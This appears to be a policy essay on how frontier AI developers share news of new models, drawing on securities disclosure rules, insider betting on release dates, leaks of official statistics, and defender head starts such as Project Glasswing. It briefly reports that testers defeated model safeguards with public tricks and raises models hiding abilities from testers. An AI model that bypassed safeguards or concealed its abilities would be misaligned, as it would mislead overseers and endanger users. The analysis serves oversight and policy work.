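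Analysts disagreed about what the news meant. The investment bank Berenberg said the reported abilities were "not new in principle". Stephens, another bank, argued that models like Mythos might increase cyber threats and so leave the need for security products intact, according to Kumaresan (2026), in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*. If Stephens was right, the shares should not have fallen. Materiality does not depend on who was right, because a fact can be important to a reasonable investor who draws the wrong conclusion from it.

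After the leak, Anthropic confirmed that it was already testing the model with early-access customers, according to a Fortune report quoted in Awesome Capital's *AI Disruption Back* (2026). Those customers knew about the model before the news cut the share prices of several listed companies by more than 5%, and they could have sold first. There is no evidence that any of them did. Regulation FD would not have applied if they had, because Anthropic was not an issuer in March and the shares were not its own. Only the customers' promises and insider-trading law restricted such sales.

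### Bets on release dates

A launch date can be worth money even if it is too minor to move a share price. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens by a stated date, and many of these contracts concern AI releases. Someone who knows the date can profit without judging how the model will affect any company's earnings.

There is good evidence that staff have used such knowledge, but weaker evidence of how often. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the company had dismissed an employee who had used its confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not name the person or describe the trades, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. According to the same report, 60 accounts held 77 suspicious positions tied to the company's release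 dates.

In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser in 2025, 13 new accounts with no history bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. That December, four accounts made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th, and it released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. These bets could have come from lucky or observant strangers, or from people tipped off by an employee.

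Prosecutors have so far tested the law on confidential information about search rankings, not about a new model. In May 2026 they charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with fraud and money laundering, alleging that he used his employer's confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). The charges are unproven. It was the first such case against an employee of a listed company, and Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) advises companies to check whether their trading policies cover these markets. Regulation FD does not cover this conduct, because the contracts are not the company's securities and an employee who misuses a secret is not acting for the company.

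Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended informed betting because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", Gizmodo reports. This argument has some merit for launch dates, since the odds do shift and the harm falls mostly on people who lose the bet, but it is much weaker for safety decisions. In October 2026, Polymarket's odds implied a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Someone with a say in such a decision, or a tester whose findings might prompt it, could have money at stake in the outcome.

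### Where importance to safety differs

Materiality depends on what matters to shareholders, and they do not always care about danger. Suppose testers at a listed developer find that they can bypass a model's safeguards against helping to make a biological weapon in an afternoon. If the company launches on schedule and keeps the finding private, its expected profits hardly change. Investors will care a great deal if the finding delays the launch by six months, but their concern will be the delay rather than the danger.

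There is little direct evidence on this point. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) said on 24 November that markets had so far treated safety concerns as "background noise", and that the risk to investors lay in models held back from sale, but it gave no price data. Anthropic had been trading for only three full days by then and OpenAI was not trading at all, so there was little to learn from either company's own shares. The Mythos leak points the other way, because it was the dangerous abilities that frightened shareholders in security companies. Cyber risk may be a special case, though, since many listed companies sell protection against it and their share prices react quickly to a new threat or a new rival.

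A parallel test would replace the investor with someone who has a duty to protect others, such as a hospital's head of security or an official who tests models. Information about a model would be important to safety if there is a substantial likelihood that such a person would consider it important in deciding what precautions to take. As in *Basic*, the test would weigh the probability of an event together with its magnitude, measured by the severity of the harm instead of the effect on the company. It would also consider the total mix of available information, so a finding that a model can explain a well-known attack would add little if older models can already explain it.

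| What the developer knows | Important to investors? | Important to safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date of a routine upgrade | Sometimes; nearly always to people betting on it | Rarely |
| The model finds unknown flaws in widely used software | Yes, at least to holders of security shares | Yes |
| Testers can beat the safeguards against biological misuse, and the launch date stands | Probably not while it stays private | Yes |
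| A flagship model will come six months late | Yes | Only if danger is the reason |

Some facts are important under both tests but have opposite implications. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that when Anthropic updated its models in the autumn of 2026, after customers had complained about refusals, it said its safeguards would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often. That is good for sales, but whether it is good for safety depends on what the safeguards still catch, which the percentage does not measure.

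The safety test is weaker than the securities test it is modeled on, partly because people responsible for safety do not share one aim. Nearly all investors want their shares to be worth more. But a hospital wants to know about attacks on hospitals, while a safety institute may care more about a model that hides its abilities from testers. Whoever applies the test therefore has to say whose precautions they are considering.

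It also lacks the rough check that a share price provides. A jump in price when news comes out gives a court evidence that the news mattered. But if a developer withholds a worrying test result and no disaster follows, nobody learns whether the result was unimportant or the developer was lucky. The probabilities are guesses, and when the possible harm is enormous, even a tiny probability makes a fact look important. Taken literally, the test could then require a developer to report almost everything, producing the flood of trivia the Supreme Court feared in 1976.

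Fixed thresholds avoid some of this guesswork. California set one in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which defines a catastrophic risk partly by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI used its own scale when it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would get the strongest of those abilities at first, Axios reports. Such thresholds are easy to apply, but they have the fault the Court found in *Basic*. An attack that would injure 40 people falls below California's injury threshold, and a model just short of a developer's "critical" level may deserve nearly the same warning.

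A developer that applies the test to itself also has reasons to read it narrowly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. It must therefore consider more than what matters to a reasonable investor. Yet *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a commentator who takes extinction risk seriously, finds that the filing mentions that risk only briefly and plays down the danger. A prospectus is written for people buying shares, so its emphasis is weak evidence of what the company tells governments. It still suggests that the staff who prepare news for investors should not be the ones to judge whether information is important for safety.

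The two tests also lead to different duties. An issuer that selectively discloses a material fact to someone the rule covers must also disclose it to the public. A fact that is important to safety, such as a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, may be one that most people should not have yet. Its importance means that somebody able to act on it should hear soon, but not necessarily that the public should hear at the same time. The mosaic principle also has to change. The SEC could let analysts combine individually immaterial facts because the result was better research. If an attacker can combine individually harmless facts into a method of attack, the developer has to judge those facts by what they reveal together.

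## Separating recipients who oversee from recipients who can profit

Regulation FD lets a company share news with some people before it tells the public. A listed AI developer can tell a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that its next model writes working cyberattacks without telling the public that day. It could also tell a newspaper reporter without breaking the rule. But if it tells a hedge fund manager who has not promised to keep the news confidential, it must announce the news at once. The SEC treated these recipients differently because it expected only the fund manager to trade on the news.

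### Who lies outside the rule

Regulation FD does not usually cover disclosures to regulators, reporters, customers, suppliers or business partners. Some people it does cover may still hear news early because they have a duty not to misuse it. For example, an investment banker who advises a company on a merger owes it a duty of trust. The SEC called such bankers, along with lawyers and accountants who advise the company, "temporary insiders." An adviser who trades on the news, or anyone who does so after promising to keep it confidential, may face insider-trading charges, because secretly exploiting information against the wishes of the person who entrusted it can be fraud.

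A promise to keep news secret may not include a promise not to trade on it. Mark Cuban, an investor, allegedly traded on news that a chief executive had told him in confidence. In 2009 a federal court in Texas held that this was fraud only if Cuban had also agreed not to use the news for his own benefit. The law professors Nagy and Painter recount in *Plugging Leaks and Lowering Levees in the Federal Government* that an appeals court set the ruling aside on other grounds. A careful developer would therefore ask early recipients to promise both to keep the news secret and not to trade on it.

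A recipient can also have more than one relationship with the developer. A hospital that tests a listed developer's model is a customer. If the hospital's endowment owns the developer's shares and the endowment's manager joins the briefing, the developer is also talking to a shareholder who might sell. Many banks own brokerages, so a bank that receives a model to protect its network may count as a market professional. In both cases the developer can stay within the rule by first getting the recipient to agree to keep the information confidential.

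When judging a sequence of disclosures, it is therefore more useful to ask what each recipient could do with the news before the public has it.

### The exemption for credit rating agencies

The history of credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, offers a test of the SEC's reasoning. In 2000 the leading agencies were registered with the SEC as investment advisers, a profession the rule covers, according to Gibson Dunn (2010), a law firm that advises the rating agency Moody's. The SEC therefore exempted them. A company could give an agency important unpublished news without a promise to keep it confidential, as long as it did so solely to obtain a rating and the agency made its ratings public. The SEC knew of no selective disclosure involving a rating agency, and it compared the agencies to the press because both publish their work.

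The exemption let rating agencies keep a source of information that share analysts had just lost. If companies' private news was valuable, rating changes should then have become more informative to investors. *Informational effects of regulation FD* (Shi, Jorion and Liu, 2005) compared the effect of rating changes on share prices before and after the rule took effect. Both upgrades and downgrades moved prices much more afterwards, so investors were apparently getting some of the private news through the ratings. But the collapse of technology shares and the Enron accounting scandal came at about the same time, and may also have made investors pay more attention to credit risk.

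If ratings had become more informative, an agency's staff also held more valuable information between a company's briefing and the published rating. The exemption was safe only as long as they neither traded on that information nor passed it on.

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis, required the SEC to remove the exemption for rating agencies, and the removal took effect on 4 October 2010. It changed little legally because a 2006 law had already taken registered agencies out of the category of investment advisers, and other rules required them to stop their staff from misusing what companies told them. The law firm Gibson Dunn told clients they did not need to change how they dealt with registered agencies. The agencies said their contracts with companies already promised confidentiality.

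The timing of ratings changed all the same, according to a study of the years 2006 to 2014 that Ashiq Ali, Ningzhong Li and Hoyoun Kyung summarise in *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). After the exemption ended, agencies became more likely to downgrade a company within five days after it announced its earnings, and the result held for windows of 10 and 30 days. The researchers infer that managers were unsure what they could still tell the agencies and held back bad news, hoping that better results would bury it, so the agencies had to wait for the public figures.

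Dodd-Frank also made agencies more liable for inaccurate ratings, so they may instead have had the bad news already and waited for the earnings to confirm it. Either way, investors got the warning later. The researchers conclude that the exemption had been useful, and their study is evidence that even a small legal doubt can delay an overseer's public statements.

### Early access to official statistics

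Government officials seldom trade on the news they receive, but they can leak it. Until July 2017, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) let ministers, advisers and other officials see market-sensitive figures up to a day before publication so that ministers could prepare their comments. The number of people who saw the figures for gross domestic product (GDP) early grew from ten or eleven in 2006 to around 50 by 2015. For some statistics, the number reportedly passed 100.

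Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, used the price of sterling against the dollar to look for signs that ten regular economic announcements had leaked between 2012 and 2019. A figure that matches expectations should not move the price, so they measured each announcement's "surprise", the published number minus the median forecast. They then checked whether sterling had started to move in the direction of the surprise before the number came out.

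Before the change of policy, sterling began to drift in the right direction about 30 minutes ahead of the figures for consumer prices, retail sales and industrial production, three of the four ONS releases that moved the market. On average, the drift made up 42% of the total movement. A typical surprise in retail sales moved sterling by about 0.22%, of which about 0.10% came before publication. Someone who knew the number and held £10 million of sterling throughout would have made roughly £22,000, nearly half of it before the figures were public. Sterling did not drift before two market-moving surveys from a private company that gave nobody early access.

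After early access ended, the drift shrank by about 94% and the reaction at release grew by 32%. The market's total response stayed about the same, so the information seems to have reached the price later, when everyone had it. The reaction to the private company's surveys weakened over the same period, which makes it unlikely that sterling had become more sensitive to economic news. The researchers also found that the 2016 Brexit referendum did not explain the change.

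None of this identifies a leaker. Kurov and colleagues call their results suggestive of leaks without claiming proof, and they had only 30 months of data after the change. Traders can also anticipate official figures by forecasting well or by buying data such as satellite images, though it is hard to see why those methods would have stopped working in July 2017. Around 50 people saw the GDP figures early, yet those figures showed no significant drift, so the number of people with early access does not by itself predict a leak.

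Other evidence suggests that ending early access does not stop all informed trading. Business Recorder reported that sterling fell sharply just before the June 2017 inflation figures came out in July, after the new policy had begun, though a single fall can have many causes. In *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (2018), the same researchers and Georg Strasser found a similar drift before 9 of the 20 U.S. economic announcements that moved markets. The drift was stronger where agencies guarded their releases less securely.

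John Pullinger, the National Statistician and head of the ONS, ended early access to the office's statistics without waiting for proof that anyone had misused it. He had cut the number of early readers and the length of their access in March 2017, but by June he thought this had not worked. In his letter, *Ending Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics Produced by ONS*, Pullinger (2017) argued that the damage to public trust outweighed the benefit. The SEC had reasoned similarly about investors in 2000. In both cases the authorities acted partly because the public could see that some people got information early, regardless of how those people used it.

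Pullinger kept one exception, for cases such as when the Bank of England may need inflation figures just before it sets interest rates, and promised that any use of it would be "fully transparent". The Office for National Statistics publishes a list of these exceptions, which in 2025 included crime and migration statistics and an exchange of letters with the Bank dated 15 September. The drift in sterling nearly disappeared while a few Bank officials still had early access. This suggests that giving early access to a few people who need a figure for a stated decision is much less risky than giving it to many people who would like to be prepared.

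The Office for National Statistics (ONS) treated journalists differently, briefing accredited news agencies shortly before publication under conditions that kept them from reporting until the release time. It ended these briefings in March 2020, when it moved its market-sensitive releases from 9:30 to 7:00 a.m. Such "lock-ins" control what recipients can do with news instead of trusting them to behave, but they can be breached, as when one person used a phone in the locked room at the US Department of Labor. The US government's review of AI models reportedly relies on similar controls.

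### Governments that hear of their own downgrades

A credit rating agency that plans to downgrade a government's debt usually tells that government several days before it tells the public, which lets officials correct mistakes. Before Standard & Poor's downgraded the United States in August 2011, Treasury officials reportedly found an error in its calculations, but the agency went ahead with the downgrade.

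The consultation also gives officials time to leak. Michaelides, Milidonis and colleagues (2015), in *The adverse effects of systematic leakage ahead of official sovereign debt rating*, studied 291 downgrades in 65 countries between 1988 and 2012. Local share indices fell about 0.8% more than expected between five and three days before the announcement. The falls were larger in countries with more corruption. They also occurred when the press reported no downgrade rumours or other bad news, which makes a leak more plausible than good forecasting. The researchers could observe only prices and news, not who spoke to whom.

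When a government shows an AI developer its draft test results, the developer can correct errors, but its staff, some of whom own shares, also learn the results before the public does.

### When officials choose whom to tell

Officials can also disclose news selectively on purpose, and Regulation FD does not stop them because it applies to companies. In July 2008 Henry Paulson, then US Treasury secretary, met privately with about a dozen hedge fund and private equity managers. The SEC later investigated whether Paulson had suggested that the government would rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two struggling mortgage companies, and whether the managers' firms had traded on what they heard. In 2014 Nagy and Painter wrote that they expected no action against anyone, and that it was unclear what Paulson had said or whether it was already public.

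The obstacle was *Dirks*, the 1983 decision under which a tip is fraudulent only if the person giving it gains personally. An official who briefs investors to hear their views on a policy usually gains nothing. As early as 1789, speculators learned from people in the Treasury and Congress of a plan to take over the states' war debts. More recently, consultants have built businesses arranging contacts between officials and investors, and according to press reports, investors have spent more than $400 million a year on "political intelligence".

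The STOCK Act (Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act), which became law on 4 April 2012, addressed part of the problem. It confirms that members of Congress, their staff and federal officials are not exempt from insider-trading law and owe a duty not to use unpublished government information for private profit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The STOCK Act, Insider Trading, and Public Financial Reporting by Federal Officials*. It also requires many of them to report their own trades sooner. But it leaves the personal-benefit test in place. An official at a testing agency who bets against a security company after seeing a new model's results risks prosecution. If the official instead describes the results to a fund manager, expecting nothing in return, the manager can generally trade on them without breaking securities law, unless the manager had promised the government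 not to.

The official may still face punishment under federal agencies' own rules on confidential information. Nagy and Painter thought these rules insufficient and proposed "fairer government disclosure", modelled on Regulation FD. One version would bar officials from giving market-moving news to certain kinds of outsider, much as the SEC's list does. They did not want to ban private conversations altogether, because officials often need to hear from people who know an industry. They also thought that most officials who share unpublished information do so for legitimate reasons.

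### What an early recipient can do with a model

The SEC's list of covered recipients would miss most of those who can profit from early access to a model, because a company can gain from that access without buying shares.

| Recipient | Reason to hear early | What else it could do with the head start |
|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | To test the model and report what it finds | Little directly, but its staff could pass the news on |
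| Security agency | To judge the threat to computer networks | Use the model, or the flaws it finds, against foreign targets |
| Ministry that buys software | To check that the model suits public services | Negotiate better terms, or press for an early launch |
| Company with early access | To repair weaknesses in its own systems | Build products before its rivals, or trade shares |

"The government" therefore covers recipients with different interests. A safety institute like Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest thing in AI to a recipient that only oversees. It has no product to sell and no power to stop a release, and its influence comes mainly from the quality of its tests and from what it tells others.

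A security agency is harder to classify. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would help it do so. It therefore has a reason to tell software makers about some flaws and keep others for itself. It might also value a long head start for reasons unrelated to the public's safety. The public record of the order's early use contains no evidence that the NSA has acted on such a motive, but the reviews are secret, so outsiders could not expect to see any.

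A ministry that buys AI systems has a customer's interests. A defence ministry that needs a model for a project, for example, may want it released quickly and may overlook a fault that a tester would report. But its experts might also be the best people to judge how the model would behave in a war. The developer can reduce the conflict of interest by giving the test version to the ministry's technical staff and keeping its own sales team out of the exchange, although it cannot control what the technical staff and the ministry's purchasing officials tell each other.

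Private partners have the most to gain commercially. A cloud-computing company might host a developer's model, own shares in the developer and sell a competing model. As a host, it needs the launch date to prepare its servers. The date is also valuable to its product team and to anyone there who decides whether to sell the developer's shares. Because the partner's employees serve different interests, the developer needs to know which of them will receive the date, not just which company they work for.

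### What the testers publish, and when

The SEC exempted rating agencies from Regulation FD because they used private information to produce public ratings. Safety institutes have sometimes met that standard by publishing their test results. On 19 November 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart, now CAISI, published their joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests, done before the model's release, covered its biological, hacking and programming abilities and its safeguards. The American testers reported that, in most cases, publicly known tricks got past the built-in safeguards they tried. Anthropic had released the model to customers on 22 October, 28 days before the results came out. The institutes published their results for OpenAI's o1 model on 18 December 2024, 13 days after its release.

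Those reports contained information the public could not easily have found out, but neither was ready on launch day. Such delays are hard to avoid when testing continues right up to a release, and a rushed report may be wrong. The delay matters most when the finding would change how people use the model. A hospital that started using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October might have added its own checks if it had known the findings about the safeguards.

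CAISI has published much less about the evaluations it announced in May 2026 than about some models it did not receive early. In September 2025, for example, it published a detailed, critical comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. It had no confidentiality agreement with DeepSeek, and anyone could already download the models. Even so, readers of CAISI's published work would learn more about the faults of a foreign competitor than about those of the American companies that cooperate with CAISI.

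A safety institute could publish a grade without the evidence behind it, as credit rating agencies do when they rate a borrower without revealing its accounts. It might state whether a model had reached a certain level of cyber ability and how many hours of attack its safeguards had resisted, while keeping the successful attacks private. Rating agencies have had decades to learn what their grades predict, but nobody yet knows how well a grade given before release predicts the harm a model does afterwards. The institute would therefore need to publish a plain description of its tests with each grade.

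### The case for confidential candour

A developer may speak freely to an overseer only if the overseer keeps what it learns confidential. The employee who knows most about a model's failures may not want to describe them where competitors, journalists and shareholders will read about them. If a developer had to publish everything it told a safety institute, it might tell the institute less, leaving it with less to act on. The study of credit ratings after 2010 gives this argument some support, since companies seem to have become more guarded about bad news when the law became less clear. Confidentiality also matters for dangerous findings, because publishing a way to defeat a safeguard helps attackers until the developer fixes the safeguard.

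Confidentiality from the public may not be enough to make a developer candid. CAISI belongs to the same department as the export-control office whose directive halted Anthropic's models in June 2026. A developer may reasonably fear that any weakness it reveals to the testers will quickly reach that office. Sharing it may be right, since a government that learns of a serious danger ought to act on it. But the developer should know beforehand who else in government will see the results and what they may use them for. Otherwise it will have the same reason to hold back as the managers who were unsure what they could tell rating agencies.

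The argument for candour justifies keeping what a developer says about its model confidential, at least for a time, but it is a much weaker reason to hide which agencies had access and why. The ONS, for example, names its early readers and gives the reasons for their access without publishing the figures ahead of time.

AI testing differs from official statistics because the existence of a new model may itself be important news, while everyone knows the next inflation figure is coming. An institute that announced a test on the day it began could move share prices and reveal the developer's plans to its competitors. It could avoid this by waiting until the developer announces the model, then publishing when it had access, which agencies took part and any other use they made of the model. This would give developers little reason to be less candid about the model's faults, and the public could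 see whether the model's overseers had also been customers.

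## Justifying a head start and setting its length

A safety institute needs access to an unreleased model to test it. A bank or a browser maker has no such task, so giving it the model before its competitors requires another justification. The best one is that some releases help attackers, and defenders who get the model on the same day as everyone else get it too late to prepare.

Suppose a developer gives everyone access at once to a model that cheaply finds unknown software flaws. An attacker has to find one flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The software's maker has to find the same flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, publish it and wait for customers to install it. Because the attacker has less to do, equal access favors the attacker, a problem the SEC did not face with earnings forecasts.

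### The 90-day custom in software security

Software security faced this problem long before AI. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program tells its maker privately and sets a date for publication. Publishing at once would inform attackers at the same time as users, and keeping the flaw secret would leave it open for the next person to find. The usual period is 90 days, sometimes with a 30-day extension. According to VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, Anthropic also allows 90 days for flaws that its own models find, plus 14 more if the maker is progressing on a fix.

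In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a public body that sets how long a software flaw is kept secret and a software maker that decides when to release a patch. The maker pays the cost of hurrying but bears only part of the harm that an attack does to its customers, so it tends to work too slowly. Publishing the flaw after a limited period does better than publishing it immediately, which exposes customers before a patch exists, or keeping it secret forever, which removes the maker's main reason to hurry.

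This pressure can easily disappear when a developer applies the custom to AI models. A software maker wants to fix the flaw, but a partner with early access to a model may be in no hurry, because its competitors are still waiting and it gains nothing by reporting that its repairs are done. A head start with no end date therefore lacks the pressure that made the 90-day custom work.

### A model in which the developer moves first

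In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) shifted the decision from the person who finds a flaw to the developer whose AI model finds flaws. They argue that the old custom works only if attackers do not already know the flaw, the maker can patch it before someone else finds it, and users install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it. AI weakens all three conditions. Anyone with a capable model may find the same flaw, and the time from a patch to a working exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

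Their model is a game with three players. The developer moves first and commits to a window during which only the defender has the new AI model. The window can last from zero weeks, which is a public release, to 48 weeks. The developer can also withhold the AI model from both sides. The attacker and the defender then compete over up to three flaws. Both take one action a week, and an action's chance of success depends on which AI model the player has.

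The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and derive one from it. Once the attacker has an exploit, it can strike every week, and each strike does damage in proportion to the share of users who have not installed the patch. The researchers set installation time at nine weeks, based on an industry average of 63 days. They solve the game backwards from the last week and compare the developer's payoff from each possible window, which is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay.

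An action that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. For Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that prompted much of this debate, the researchers estimate a weekly probability of 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit. An attacker using it would need 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks. A defender would need about 10 weeks to find the flaw, write a patch (0.31), test it (0.37) and ship it, which takes one week. The same arithmetic for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives the other figures in this table.

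| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker ready after | Patch shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The patch arrives first only when the defender alone has the new model. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the capability gap between the two sides matters more than the level they share. In their full calculation, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and raised the defender's welfare only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. Leaving the attacker a generation behind raised the defender's welfare to −9.47 and cut the frequency of attacks to 0.26.

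The researchers attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of tasks, but their estimates suggest this is only part of the reason. With GPT-4o on both sides, the same calculation has the defender shipping a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker ready after 39. The attacker first takes the lead with Claude Opus 4.5, and the lead is widest with Mythos Preview, which improved most at attacking. If a model improved mainly at writing and testing patches, defenders might not need a head start.

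Nobody can observe these weekly probabilities directly, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them from test results while playing five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. To allow for disagreements among the five, the researchers drew 150 sets of probabilities for each of four steps from one model to the next and solved the game again for each set. A pre-release gave the developer its best payoff in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the step, with the highest share for the step to Mythos Preview. The draws don't account for errors that all five experts shared, and there are probably several because the same model played them all.

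The case for having a window is more certain than its best length. For Mythos Preview, the best window had a median length of 12 weeks when the two sides competed over one flaw, but was 24 weeks when they competed over two. The best length also depends on the penalty for delay. The researchers set it at 0.05 a week, which is within the range where a limited window is best, but a high enough penalty makes immediate release best. They say their model identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration.

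Other assumptions favor early access. The attacker cannot steal the new model or get an equivalent one elsewhere during the window, and a single defender acts for every user of the software. The researchers also let the defender see the attacker's progress, which overstates the defender's strength with or without a window.

### A race over 14, 30 and 90 days

A simpler example shows how much each extra week helps protect users. Suppose a software maker gets the new model on day 0, finds a flaw at once and ships a patch on day 14. In May, Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at about two weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Users then install the patch at a steady rate over 63 days, so everyone is protected by day 77. Attackers need a week with the model to build an exploit.

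The table gives exposure in full days, so a day on which half the users lack the patch counts as half a day. The last column covers the case where attackers get an equivalent model from another source on day 30.

| Head start | Attacks begin | Users unprotected then | Total exposure | Exposure with a rival model on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 7 | 100% | 38.5 days | 38.5 days |
| 14 days | Day 21 | 89% | 24.9 days | 24.9 days |
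| 30 days | Day 37 | 63% | 12.7 days | 12.7 days |
| 90 days | Day 97 | 0% | 0 days | 12.7 days |

A 14-day head start gives the maker time to write the patch but leaves most users without it. Thirty days removes two-thirds of the exposure. Ninety days removes all of it, unless attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, in which case the last 60 days add no protection.

The patch may also help attackers. If they could use older tools to derive an exploit from it on the day it appeared, total exposure would be 31.5 days under any of the three windows, only a week less than with no head start. In that case, installing patches faster would protect users more than lengthening the window.

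Repairs do not all take 14 days, and Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula that allows for this. The chance that a defender finishes before the public release, and before attackers obtain a substitute for the model, is

*P* = *d*/(*d* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *s*)*w*))

where *d* is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, *s* is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *w* is the window in years. Commey's illustrative values are 2.5 for *d* and 0.95 for *s*, which means that a defender takes 146 days on average and an attacker just over a year. The chance of success is then 9% for a 14-day window, 18% for 30 days and 42% for 90 days. Even an endless window would reach only 72%, because some attackers would get there first.

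The right length for a head start depends on how the software reaches its users. Fourteen days may be enough for a company that runs its product on its own servers and can patch them itself. Software that customers have to install needs closer to 90 days. Thirty days is a compromise, and may be the longest useful window if a rival is about to release a similar model. The 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 is not a guide to this length, because it applies to the government's access before the partners receive the model.

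Commey recommends tying the window to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. But milestones alone would again give partners a reason to be slow. A better arrangement would set a last day in advance and end the window earlier if the repairs are finished.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a head start of this kind on 7 April 2026, when it announced that it would give Mythos Preview to selected organizations for defensive work but not to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. It also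 gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It never set an end date for the partners' advantage. In October it announced that the partners would move to the "Specialized Access" tier of a program for verified security professionals. Their head start had become ongoing privileged access, for which other professionals could now apply.

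Some partners made good use of their early access. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. In a May update, Anthropic said that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Both companies resemble the defender in Landolt's model, since they control their own code and employ people to fix it.

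Open-source software fared worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, reported flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and lists the findings in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported on 9 November that the ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that maintainers had received another 4,866 reports, Anthropic had yet to report 193 flaws, and the remaining entries were duplicates or withdrawn.

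Anthropic's own count of patched flaws is higher. As of 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Glasswing* (2026), an article in the German trade publication KIberblick, the 217 are the patched flaws that the ledger also marks "fixed", and the ledger omits repairs partners make to their own products.

The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. Over the same period, the broader count on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 from the 421 patches noted in VulnCheck's September analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

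The backlog grew even on the broader count. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's dashboard as showing 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May, which left 1,499 unpatched. By November, 4,458 were unpatched. More than half of the reports had entered the ledger since early September, so their 90 days had not yet run out.

Landolt and colleagues found that writing and testing patches affected the success of attacks more than any other step, and assumed that better AI would speed up both. In Glasswing, much of the delay came from people. By October, reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down in May. By November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of 34 reports and found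 that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. A longer window does little for a maintainer who lacks time to read reports. Money for staff would help more, but Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in free use of its model as in donations.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if the head start had worked, so it does not show which explanation is right.

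### Leaks, rediscovery and the defenders left out

A secret that 200 organizations share may leak. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking in any month, the chance of at least one leak in three months would be about 14% with 50 organizations and 45% with 200. News of Mythos leaked in March, before the program was announced. But knowing that a model exists does not give attackers access to it, and the partners used Mythos Preview over the internet, so Anthropic could cut off a stolen account.

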